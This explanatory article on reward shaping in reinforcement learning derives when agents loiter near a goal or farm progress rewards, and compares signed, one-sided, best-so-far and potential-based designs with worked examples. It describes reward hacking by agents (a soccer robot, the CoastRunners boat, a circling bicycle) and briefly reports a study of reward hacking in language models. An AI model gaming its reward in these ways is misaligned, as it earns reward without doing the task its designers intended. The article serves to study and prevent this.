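# Capped and progress-based reward shaping in reinforcement learning

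## Shaping rewards and why agents linger near a goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. In reward shaping, the designer adds small rewards for steps toward the goal, so that the program can start learning before it first completes the task. The idea comes from animal training. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) explains that an animal fed only for pressing a lever may take a long time to press it by accident, so the trainer also feeds it for approaching the lever.

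A well-known flaw of the technique is that a program rewarded for being near the goal can sometimes earn more by staying there than by finishing. At least in simple cases, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to predict when this will happen.

### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of a robot and its joints or the arrangement of pieces on a board. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until something ends it.

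The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ on the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 is worth 9.9 if it arrives one step later and about 3.7 if it arrives a hundred steps later. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return ("expected" because the environment may be partly random), and the return is the search's only guide. A designer who wants a robot to score goals has to express that aim as numerical rewards, and the agent will learn whatever behavior earns the highest return, including behavior the designer didn't anticipate.

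The outcome reward is for achieving the task itself, such as reaching the goal. A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds during training to guide the agent towards that outcome. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) writes the training reward as R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the shaping reward. The agent learns from this sum, although the designer cares only about R.

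### Why outcome rewards alone teach slowly

In a simple example, an agent starts against the wall at one end of a corridor, 10 steps from the goal at the other end. On each step it can move forward, move back or stay put. Reaching the goal gives a reward of R = 10 and ends the episode. All other rewards are zero, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99.

Ten steps forward solve the task, but an untrained agent choosing its actions at random takes 165 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time. In a corridor of 100 steps, it takes about 15,000. Until it reaches the goal, every reward is zero, so it has no basis for preferring one action to another. If any action other than a step forward sent the agent back to the start, the 10-step corridor would take about 88,600 random steps on average, and each extra square would roughly triple that number.

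Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains that an agent whose initial estimates of future reward are too low may need time exponential in the size of the state and action space to find a goal even once. Starting with estimates that are too high reduces this to polynomial time when the environment is deterministic. Andre and Teller describe a similar difficulty in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, where they bred a simulated soccer team by genetic programming, a method that selects and recombines programs according to a fitness score. They judged that a fitness score based only on goals would make the learning problem almost insurmountable, because scoring even once was so unlikely.

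An agent that has reached the goal once still doesn't know which of its actions helped. After wandering for 165 steps, it has one reward and 165 actions that might have earned it, most of them useless. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Laud measures its severity by what he calls the reward horizon, the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately. He argues that the purpose of shaping is to shorten that delay.

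### The loitering condition

A designer might add a proximity reward, a shaping reward for being near the goal, to help the agent along the corridor. Suppose the agent receives 0.2 for each step that ends on the square beside the goal. This looks harmless, since it is a fiftieth of the outcome reward.

Now put the agent on that square. If it steps onto the goal at once, its return from there is 10. If it waits for one step and then finishes, it gets 0.2 for waiting and a goal reward that the delay has reduced to 9.9, which makes 10.1. Waiting is better. Writing p for the proximity reward, waiting one more step pays when

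p + γR > R, or equivalently p > (1 − γ)R.

The right-hand side is how much outcome reward the agent loses by collecting it one step later. In the corridor, this is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the proximity reward is twice that.

Nothing in the condition depends on how long the agent has already waited. If the first wait pays, so does the next one, and the one after that. An agent that waits n steps and then finishes gets p(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿR, which gives these returns from the square beside the goal:

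| Steps waited before finishing | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 10.10 |
| 10 | 10.96 |
| 100 | 16.34 |
| Never finishes | 20.00 |

The last figure is p/(1 − γ), or 0.2/0.01. From the start of the corridor, walking straight to the goal is worth about 9.3 (including one proximity reward on the way), and walking to the last square and stopping there is worth about 18.5. So the best policy under the shaped reward is loitering, which means staying near the goal to collect shaping reward and never completing the task.

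Under this condition, a higher γ makes loitering more likely. Designers often raise γ so that distant goals still count, but this also reduces what the agent loses by delaying. At γ = 0.999, any proximity reward above 0.01 is enough to cause loitering. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1, and the agent in the corridor would go straight to the goal. With no discounting, the agent loses nothing by delaying, so any positive proximity reward causes loitering. Raising the outcome reward makes loitering less likely, and in the corridor any outcome reward above 20 would make finishing the better choice.

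Small details of the environment can also change whether lingering is worth more than finishing. An agent that had to move on every step could collect the 0.2 only every other step, by moving back and forth. That would be worth about 9.95, slightly less than finishing.

In most real tasks the last step can fail, and the expected return from attempting it should then replace R. If an attempt on the goal succeeds half the time and otherwise ends the episode with nothing, the threshold in the corridor falls from 0.1 to 0.05. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of an agent that earns reward for balancing a bicycle and has to ride it to a distant goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

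Loitering is even more likely early in training, because the agent has to rely on its own estimate of what finishing is worth. If it has never reached the goal, that estimate may be close to zero, so almost any proximity reward looks better. A reward that passes the test in theory can therefore still produce loitering for a while, and if the agent stops exploring before it reaches the goal, it may never learn that finishing is worth more.

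### What a time limit and a step cost change

A time limit ends the episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the agent has not reached the goal. The agent can no longer linger forever, but it may still get more reward by lingering until the limit than by finishing. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent in the corridor can reach the square beside the goal with 91 steps left. Staying there until the limit is worth about 12, against 10 for finishing. With a limit of 50 steps, it has 41 left, and staying is worth about 6.8. The break-even point is 69 remaining steps.

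Those figures assume that the agent does the same thing every time it is on that square. An agent that can observe the clock can do better by waiting until the last possible step and then finishing, which is worth about 13.3 under the 50-step limit. This agent completes the task in every episode but spends 40 steps of each one standing next to the goal, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would miss the problem.

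Another common measure is a step penalty, a small amount c subtracted from the reward on every step until the episode ends. Waiting then has to make up for an extra penalty as well as the delay, so the condition for waiting becomes p > (1 − γ)R + γc. In the corridor, the penalty has to exceed about 0.101 to stop the loitering, so a penalty of 0.1 is slightly too small.

A step cost prevents lingering only if it is large enough relative to the shaping reward. Klassen's slides give an example where it is much too small. The goal is worth 100, the step cost is 1, there is no discounting, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore gives a net reward of 2, and a step back gives −1. An agent that goes round in a loop gains reward on every lap, and with enough laps it collects more than the goal is worth. Step costs also make every way of ending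 an episode more attractive, including bad ones such as falling into a hole.

### Loitering as a form of reward hacking

Reward hacking is the general name for behaviour that earns high reward without achieving what the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this behaviour *specification gaming*, the title of their article, and had collected around 60 examples by the time they wrote it. Badly designed shaping is one of the causes they list. Others include an incomplete description of the outcome, mistakes in a reward learned from human feedback, and simulator bugs.

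One of their examples shows how loitering differs from other kinds of reward hacking. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The outcome reward itself was wrong, so adjusting shaping rewards would not have fixed the problem. In the corridor, the outcome reward is correct. The agent could collect it at any time, but passes it up because it can get more from the shaping rewards. This makes loitering one of the easier kinds of reward hacking to fix, because the designer can leave the definition of success alone and change only the shaping rewards.

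Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a stronger learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. Loitering fits this pattern. An agent that stays beside the goal but still takes a third of its actions at random will reach the goal by accident after about ten steps on average. As random actions become rarer during training, the agent stays beside the goal longer, so the success rate falls while the return rises.

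Researchers now look for reward hacking in language models as well. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. It reports that producing reward hacking through reinforcement learning was harder than the team had expected, so an agent will not necessarily find a loophole in its reward.

### The soccer robot and the boat

The best-known case of loitering involves a soccer robot. Its designers wanted it to score and added a shaping reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible. In Parr's retelling, it never tried to score. The catalogue *Specification Gaming Examples* lists the source as *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). That paper is about which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

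The loitering condition suggests why the shaping reward for contact produced this behaviour. The robot earned a reward immediately for each touch, while lining up a shot meant giving up touches for a goal that a half-trained robot would seldom score. Neither the catalogue nor Parr reports the size of the two rewards, so readers cannot check the arithmetic, and the story is best taken as an illustration.

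Robot soccer still relies on rewards of this sort, which designers keep small relative to the reward for scoring. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a goal has a weight of 1000 and speed towards the ball a weight of 0.05. If γ were 0.99, delaying a guaranteed goal by one step would reduce its discounted value by 10, which is 200 times the reward for moving towards the ball at a speed of 1 for one step. That margin would vanish for a robot with only one chance in 200 of scoring.

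Much of the incentive to linger near a goal exists because finishing usually ends the rewards. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) describes a robot that gets +1 for every step on which its head camera has the ball in view, a reward it could in principle collect by standing and watching. But its training runs in continuous cycles of searching, approaching and kicking, so a kick leads to another chance to see the ball.

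A proximity reward is sometimes correct because staying near the goal is the task. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) uses a dribbling drill that gives more reward the closer the ball is to a target, and it measures success by the same quantity. An agent that keeps the ball near the target is therefore doing what it should.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the other famous case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle widely and knock over three targets, timing each lap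 so that the targets had just reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI those points were the game's own score. The distinction matters because the two kinds of reward call for different fixes. The soccer robot's designers had added a reward that competed with scoring and could have removed it, whereas the boat's designers had no separate reward for finishing and would have had to add one. In both cases, the agent could repeatedly collect a reward without getting any closer to the end of the task. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a similar result from the Atari game Elevator Action, where the agent stayed on the first floor and kept killing the first enemy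 for a small reward each time.

Andre and Teller's scoring system for their simulated team rewarded closeness to the ball without this problem. A player's score for getting near the ball depended on how much it had reduced its initial distance, and could never exceed a thousandth of a point, while scoring a goal was worth a whole point. Standing beside the ball for the rest of the game added nothing. The design combines simple versions of two remedies that can also be used separately. One is to reward an agent only for reducing the distance to its goal, so that waiting beside the goal adds nothing. The other is to cap the total shaping reward an agent can collect in an episode, so that lingering adds nothing once the agent reaches the cap.

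## Three ways to pay for a reduction in distance

A reward for reducing the distance to the goal also needs a rule for when the agent moves away. A signed progress reward takes back what the agent earned for the ground it loses. A one-sided progress reward lets the agent keep that amount and earn it again on the way back. A best-so-far progress reward also lets the agent keep it, but gives nothing more until the agent gets closer to the goal than it has been before. An agent that heads straight for the goal earns the same under all three, so a designer who looks only at direct runs will see no difference.

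### The formulas in the corridor

Let dₜ be the distance to the goal after step t, d₀ the distance at the start, and k the payment per unit of distance. The reward for step t is then:

signed: k(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)

one-sided: k × max(0, dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)

best-so-far: k × max(0, mₜ₋₁ − dₜ)

Here mₜ₋₁ is the smallest distance the agent has reached in the episode before step t, including the starting distance. The expression max(0, x) equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

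Suppose k is 0.5 in the 10-step corridor, with the outcome reward still 10 and γ still 0.99. An agent that walks straight to the goal receives ten shaping rewards of 0.5 and then the outcome reward. Its discounted return from the start is about 13.9 under each formula.

Suppose the agent is on the square beside the goal, steps back, and then steps forward again. The signed form gives a reward of −0.5 for the step back and +0.5 for the return. The one-sided form gives 0 for the step back and +0.5 for the return. The best-so-far form gives 0 for both, because neither step brings the agent closer to the goal than it has already been.

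### Why signed payments cancel

Without discounting, the signed payments over an episode of n steps add up to

k(d₀ − d₁) + k(d₁ − d₂) + … + k(dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = k(d₀ − dₙ).

Every distance between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In the corridor, an agent that reaches the goal has collected 0.5 × 10 = 5 in shaping reward, whatever route it took. The untrained agent that stumbles about for 165 steps before its first success gets the same 5 as one that walks straight there. A round trip from any square back to itself earns nothing. (With discounting the cancellation is slightly inexact, because the later of two equal payments counts for less.)

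This removes the incentive to linger. An agent beside the goal has already received 4.5 of the 5. It earns nothing by staying, while finishing at once is worth 10.5 and waiting one step first reduces that to about 10.4. The designer no longer has to keep the shaping reward below a threshold, as a proximity reward requires.

The drawback appears when an agent must first move away from the goal to reach it. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a standard test problem of this kind, in which a car's engine is too weak to climb a steep hill, so the car has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. If a designer added a signed progress reward based on the distance to the hilltop, the car would lose reward throughout the retreat and regain it only during the climb. Because the car would regain everything it lost, the reward would not favor a worse route. But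 an agent that has never completed the climb has only experienced the loss, so it may stop backing up.

### Why one-sided payments invite farming

The one-sided form looks like a natural answer to this problem, since it makes retreating free. It also makes every retreat an opportunity to earn the same reward again. An agent that rocks back and forth beside the goal gets 0.5 on every second step, starting with the second, which is worth

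0.5γ/(1 − γ²) = 0.495/0.0199 ≈ 24.9.

Finishing from the same square is worth 10.5. From the start of the corridor, the best policy is to walk to the last square and step back and forth there forever, for a return of about 27.0, compared with 13.9 for reaching the goal. This policy takes the same first nine steps as one that reaches the goal and differs only from the tenth.

Players of video games use the word farming for repeating an easy action to collect its reward over and over. Whether it pays here depends on a comparison like the one for loitering. One round trip earns γk and delays the rest of the return by two steps, so the agent gains by making it when

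γk > (1 − γ²)(R + k).

In the corridor, this holds for any k above about 0.205. A designer who wanted a one-sided reward could therefore keep k below that figure or raise the outcome reward above about 24.4. As with loitering, these thresholds work only once the agent has learned the value of finishing.

Farming also distorts the early episodes, when the agent moves at random. In its 165 random steps, the untrained agent makes on average 55 moves forward and 45 back. Without discounting, the one-sided form gives it a total reward of 27.5 for the forward moves, more than five times the shaping reward for walking straight to the goal. A flickering sensor can produce the same effect in a stationary robot, which would receive some reward each time its measured distance fell.

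### The bicycle that rode in circles

In the classic example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. For balancing alone, the reward was 0 on each step and −1 for a fall. Riding to a distant goal needed more guidance, so in their first attempts they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

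On each lap the bicycle spends half its time approaching the goal and half moving away. If the goal is far off, the bicycle gets closer by one diameter of its circle, 40 to 100 meters, and then moves away by the same amount. The one-sided reward gives credit for the approach on every lap, whereas a signed reward would add up to zero over the lap.

However, the agent would have earned more shaping reward per meter by riding straight at the goal. A lap is π times as long as its diameter, so circling earned only about a third as much. Randløv gives the bicycle's speed as 2.8 km in 1,000 seconds. At that speed, and ignoring discounting, the agent would have to circle for about 19 minutes to match the shaping reward for a direct ride of 1 km. It circled partly because circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle. The agent had barely learned to balance, and circling kept it upright while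 earning reward on every lap, so it had little reason to try anything else. A designer who calculates only the best policy can miss this kind of failure.

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, describes a simpler experiment that isolates the reward from the physics of the bicycle. The agent started in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right. It received a reward of 1 for every move right or down and no penalty for moving left or up, with γ = 0.99. Its performance, averaged across 50 runs, got worse over 100 episodes of training. It learned to collect rewards by moving in a loop, and gradually stopped pursuing the goal.

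The arithmetic is the same as in the corridor. Rocking beside the goal is worth about 49.7, so finishing is better only if the goal itself is worth more than about 49 single moves. The grid also has a second weakness, which is that it rewards the agent for choosing "right" or "down" whatever the result. If the grid leaves an agent in place when it walks into the edge, as many do, the agent could push against the right-hand wall and collect a reward of 1 on every step. Rewarding the measured change in distance prevents this but doesn't prevent the rocking.

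Harutyunyan and colleagues then converted the same rewards into a form that the agent cannot accumulate by moving back and forth, using estimates it learns alongside the main task. This agent learned considerably faster than one without shaping. They also mention the simpler option of basing the shaping on the sum of the agent's two coordinates, which in this grid amounts to a signed progress reward, apart from the discount. That option does better at first because it requires no extra learning. The hint to move right and down was therefore sound, and the earlier agent failed because it could keep the reward when it moved back.

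Lagoudakis and Parr used a signed progress reward for the bicycle task in *Model-Free Least Squares Policy Iteration*. They based their simulator on the 1998 model and placed the goal 1 km away, at a right angle to the bicycle's initial heading. The shaping reward was 0.01 times the net change in distance to the goal, in meters, so a completed ride earned 10 in total before discounting. Successful policies usually reached the goal after riding about 1 km, close to the shortest possible route.

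This result is encouraging for signed rewards, but it is not a controlled comparison, because Lagoudakis and Parr also used a different learning algorithm and added a second shaping reward for keeping the bicycle upright. They admitted to "some slight unease" about how much shaping and tuning the problem had needed. As a check, they repeated some runs with a discount factor of zero, so that the agent considered only its immediate reward. Those bicycles crashed at once, which shows that even with shaping, the agent still had to learn to account for later rewards.

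### A one-sided term that does no harm

Designers still use one-sided progress rewards, sometimes with good reason. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal behind two pillars that it could not see. The straight line from the start to the goal always crosses at least one pillar, so the arm has to go round. Hao included a one-sided progress term in the reward because it adds no penalty when a detour takes the arm away from the goal.

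Taken alone, this term would have the weakness that sent the bicycle in circles. But the arm receives it together with several others. With distances in meters, the reward for each step is

−dₜ + max(0, dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.05 − other penalties,

plus 5 on arrival. The 0.05 is a step cost. The other penalties are for colliding with a pillar, coming too close to one, rising above the pillars and changing speed abruptly. The episode ends when the arm comes within 3 cm of the goal, or after 100 steps.

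Suppose the arm hovers just outside the 3 cm limit and tries to collect the progress reward repeatedly by moving back a distance s and then returning. It receives s for the return, but over the two steps it loses (0.03 + s) + 0.03 through the distance penalty and 0.10 through the step penalty. The total is −0.16 for any s, because the extra distance penalty from moving back cancels the reward for returning. Standing still for two steps gives the same total.

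The cancellation depends on the coefficient of the progress term, which Hao set to 1, the same as that of the distance penalty. With strokes of 5 cm, rocking would produce a net gain in reward if the coefficient rose above 4.2. The penalty on abrupt changes of speed would not prevent this. It applies to the size of the movement and not its direction, so an arm that reverses at constant speed incurs no penalty.

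Ending the episode at the goal would not by itself prevent farming, since the arm can stay just short of it, but in this design it makes finishing more attractive. Every step near the goal has a negative reward, so an arm that arrives collects 5 and stops losing reward. Even without the distance penalty and the step cost, an arm that knew how to reach the goal would do better to finish. A 5 cm round trip would earn it about 0.05, while the two-step delay would reduce the discounted value of the bonus by about 0.10. An arm that had not yet learned to succeed would lack that incentive, so the distance penalty and step cost matter most for it.

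The experiments also indicate that the progress term is harmless here, and they suggest it is of little use. Hao trained 30 copies of the arm with the term and 30 without it. With pillars of the size used in training, the arm reached the goal without a collision in 94.3 percent of trials with the term and 93.7 percent without it. With the largest pillars, the figures were 89.4 and 88.3 percent. The two groups learned to avoid collisions equally fast. The distance penalty already encourages the arm to approach the goal, so a further reward for doing so adds little. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for using a one-sided progress term in a reward that has no distance penalty.

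### Paying only for a new closest distance

The best-so-far form also lets the agent make a detour without a charge, and it cannot be farmed. Each payment is for a reduction in the closest distance reached, and that closest distance never goes back up. The payments therefore telescope in the same way as signed ones:

total = k × (starting distance − closest distance reached) ≤ k × starting distance.

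In the corridor the limit is 5, and an agent can reach it only by arriving at the goal. Moving back and forth beside the goal earns nothing, while finishing is still worth 10.5. If the agent has to retreat three squares to get around an obstacle, it loses nothing on the way out and earns nothing on the way back. It starts earning rewards again once it passes its previous closest point. Under the signed form, the same detour would subtract 1.5 and then add it back. Under the one-sided form, it would add 1.5 to the agent's total, whether or not there was an obstacle.

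The drawback of this freedom is that the agent can go a long time without guidance. If it gets within one step of the goal and then wanders back to the far wall, it receives no shaping reward while it returns, just as it would if it stayed at the wall. Discounting gives it a reason to return quickly, but only once it has some estimate of the goal's value. A signed reward would have penalized each step away from the goal and rewarded each step toward it. The best-so-far form also gives no guidance when the measured distance is misleading and the agent's closest point is a dead end, since the agent may have to travel a long way before it receives any more shaping reward.

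*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) uses best-so-far rewards to train simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands. The robot must pick up an object from a table and either move it to a target position, sometimes in a particular orientation, or throw it into a container. The reward changes as the attempt proceeds.

While the hand approaches the object, the agent receives a reward of α × max(d_closest − d, 0), where d is the hand's current distance from the object, d_closest is the smallest distance so far in the attempt and α is a weight. Once the robot has lifted the object, a second term of the same form rewards moving the object closer to its target. The agent also receives a large one-off reward when the object reaches the target. Petrenko and colleagues point out that the initial distances limit the total reward from both progress terms. They say this prevents reward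 hacking in which the agent stays "close but not quite at the goal" to keep collecting reward.

That guarantee does not cover the stage in between. Until the object is 15 cm above the table, the robot earns a reward on every step proportional to the object's current height. This is a proximity reward, so the robot could loiter by holding the object at 14 cm. But it has an incentive to continue, because crossing the 15 cm line earns a one-off bonus and unlocks the rewards for approaching the target. Each attempt also has a time limit, and a failed attempt ends the episode, so a robot that loiters gives up the rewards of later attempts.

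Those later attempts also show how a bounded reward can work in a repeating task. After each success, the robot gets a new target and the record of its closest distance is reset. Over a long episode, the robot can therefore collect far more progress reward than the first distance would allow, but only by succeeding. If it could trigger a reset without succeeding, it could do so repeatedly to collect more reward.

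Petrenko and colleagues also kept the stages separate. If the robot could earn the lifting and target rewards at the same time, they explain, it might slide the object along the table to the edge nearest the target and stop there, because trying to lift the object would risk dropping it. Capping the total reward would not prevent this, because the robot could still end up in the wrong place while earning each reward only once. They also included the closest distances in the policy's inputs, because without them the policy could not determine which movements would still earn a reward.

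An agent can also keep a record of places instead of distances. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moves through a network of street panoramas and has to get within 100 meters of a goal. Once it is less than 200 meters away, it receives early rewards that grow as it gets nearer. At 150 meters, one early reward is worth half the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that could collect these repeatedly would soon earn more than it would by reaching the goal, so it receives them only when it is getting closer, and only once for each panorama.

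With only the first restriction, the agent could have collected rewards indefinitely, as the bicycle did. Adding the second caps the total reward, but the cap depends on how many panoramas lie near the goal, not on how far away the agent started. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* acknowledges that an agent could collect slightly more reward by taking a longer path. A best-so-far reward proportional to the reduction in distance would give the same total for both paths.

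### Charging more for retreat than for advance

A designer can also set separate rates, with a reward of k for each unit of advance and a penalty of q for each unit of retreat. The signed form has q = k and the one-sided form has q = 0. A penalty between these two values may be too small to stop the farming. If the corridor task gives 0.5 for a step forward and subtracts 0.25 for a step back, rocking beside the goal still returns about 12.3, compared with 10.5 for finishing. Finishing becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds about 0.29, and an agent that doesn't yet know about the goal would still gain from rocking at any penalty below 0.495.

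Setting q above k turns every round trip into a loss. With 0.5 for a step forward and 0.75 for a step back, the agent loses 0.25 each time it rocks. This provides a margin of safety, including against the small errors that discounting introduces into the signed form. Without discounting, the total over an episode is

k(d₀ − dₙ) − (q − k) × total distance retreated.

The second part penalizes backtracking, including necessary detours. An agent that has to go back three squares to get round an obstacle receives 0.75 less reward than under the signed form. With an outcome reward of 10, this is unlikely to change the best policy, but in a maze with long dead ends the penalty could exceed the reward for getting out.

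The extra penalty for retreating has its greatest effect at the start of training. The untrained agent that makes 55 random moves forward and 45 back gets a total shaping reward of −6.25, compared with 5 under the signed form. An agent that stands still gets zero, so until the agent finds the goal, it has some incentive not to move. The extra penalty makes most sense where retreating does harm or where the designer knows that the agent never needs to retreat. In other cases, the signed form already removes any gain from going in circles, and it discourages exploration less.

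The table compares the undiscounted rewards in the corridor. On the detour, the agent has to retreat three squares and then come back.

| Progress reward | One step back and one forward | Detour: way out, then way back | Standing still | What the reward calculation must remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0 | −1.5, then +1.5 | 0 | Previous distance |
| One-sided | +0.5, every time | 0, then +1.5 | 0 | Previous distance |
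| Best-so-far | 0, once the agent has been there before | 0, then 0 | 0 | Closest distance in the episode |
| Unequal (0.5 forward, 0.75 back) | −0.25 | −2.25, then +1.5 | 0 | Previous distance |

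## Getting the discount and the end of the episode right

Signed progress rewards cancel exactly over a round trip only if the return is undiscounted. Most learning algorithms discount and most episodes end, and each of these leaves a remainder that can make the wrong policy optimal. A small change to the formula removes the remainder, provided that the designer also treats the last step of the episode correctly.

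### The potential-based form

A potential, written Φ, is a number that the designer assigns to each state to say how promising it is. In the corridor, a natural choice is Φ = 0.5 × (10 − d), which rises from 0 at the starting wall to 4.5 on the square beside the goal. A signed progress reward is then the plain difference Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). Potential-based shaping multiplies the new potential by the discount factor first:

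F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal with this shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any potential, even a badly mistaken one. In Klassen's statement of the theorem, the environment has a finite number of states and γ is the discount factor of the task itself. If there is no discounting, every policy must also eventually reach an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and which gives no further reward.

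The proof is another telescoping sum. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the episode goes on, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change its starting state, so the shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy. This preserves both the ranking of policies and the differences between their returns, so a policy that is close to optimal under the shaped reward is equally close under the original.

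The table shows the discounted shaping reward, without the outcome reward, for three policies in the corridor with γ = 0.99. The last row uses the negative distance to the goal as the potential.

| Shaping reward | Stand at the start forever | Stop beside the goal forever | Walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain differences, Φ = 0.5 × (10 − d) | 0 | 4.32 | 4.78 |
| Potential-based, same Φ, counted as 0 at the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
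| Potential-based, Φ = −0.5 × d | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With either potential-based reward, the three policies tie, so only the outcome reward distinguishes them. Plain differences reward the agent for getting close to the goal, whether or not it finishes.

The theorem assumes that the potential depends only on the state. Researchers have since extended it, for example to potentials that change over time, but some extensions have turned out to be unsafe. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in the conversion that Harutyunyan and colleagues had used to fix the one-sided reward in their grid. The conversion worked in that experiment, but it can change the optimal policy.

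### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer must choose the shaping reward without knowing how actions lead from one state to another. For any shaping reward of a different form, there is an environment in which it changes the best policy, so using it may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Such a reward may still leave the best policy unchanged in the designer's own environment.

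In the corridor, for example, a proximity reward of 0.05 on the last square is not potential-based, yet it does no harm because it is below the loitering threshold of 0.1. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a designer who knows the transition probabilities can find other harmless forms, such as a shaping reward with the same expected value for every action in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. So a reward can be harmless without being potential-based, but its designer has to check it against the particular environment, and check again if the environment changes.

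### Shaping as a first guess

Many learning algorithms store an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as raising the initial Q-values in each state by that state's potential. Given the same experience, an agent with shaping rewards and an agent with raised initial Q-values update their Q-values by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state. This condition holds for always taking the action with the highest Q-value and for the most common ways of exploring.

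The equivalence makes the theorem less surprising, because a potential is a first guess at how much each state is worth, and experience eventually overrides it. The theorem does not cover how long that takes, and Wiewiora warns that a poorly chosen potential can slow learning. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. Klassen notes that the shaped value of every state is then zero, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

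When an agent keeps its estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends initializing the table with the potentials instead of using shaping rewards. Shaping rewards may still be useful when the states are continuous, as they are for most robots.

### What plain differences reward under discounting

A designer who leaves out the γ gets the signed progress reward, and a line of algebra shows what it adds:

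Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next).

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, which cannot affect the choice of policy. The rest is a proximity reward, paid at every step in proportion to the potential of the state the agent has just reached. Over an endless episode, the plain differences add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The incentive to be near the goal has therefore returned, but it is bounded. If no potential exceeds Φ_max, the square bracket cannot exceed Φ_max/(1 − γ), and the whole sum cannot exceed Φ_max − Φ(s₀). In the corridor that limit is 5, however long the agent stays, whereas the proximity reward of 0.2 that caused the original loitering could total up to 20.

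The incentive does not by itself make an agent stop short of the goal. If the episode ends in a state s_T, the last potential enters the sum as γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T), which is what the agent would collect by staying in that state forever. Finishing therefore earns as much as reaching the highest potential and holding it, which is why walking to the goal earns 4.78 in the table and stopping beside it earns 4.32. An agent that can finish reliably will still do so, even without an outcome reward.

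### When the last step is risky

A problem arises when an attempt to finish can fail. Suppose a robot measures its progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and has reached 0.9. An attempt at the last step succeeds with probability q, and success ends the episode. If the attempt fails, the robot drops the part somewhere it can't reach, and its progress falls to 0.3 and stays there.

Under plain differences with no outcome reward, success pays 0.1, failure costs 0.6 and waiting pays nothing. The robot gains by trying only if

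0.1q > 0.6(1 − q), or q > 0.857.

A robot that would succeed four times out of five gets a higher expected return by standing still than by trying. Adding an outcome reward of 1 raises the reward for success to 1.1 and lowers the success probability above which trying is better to 0.6/1.7, or 0.353. An outcome reward of 10 would lower it to 0.056.

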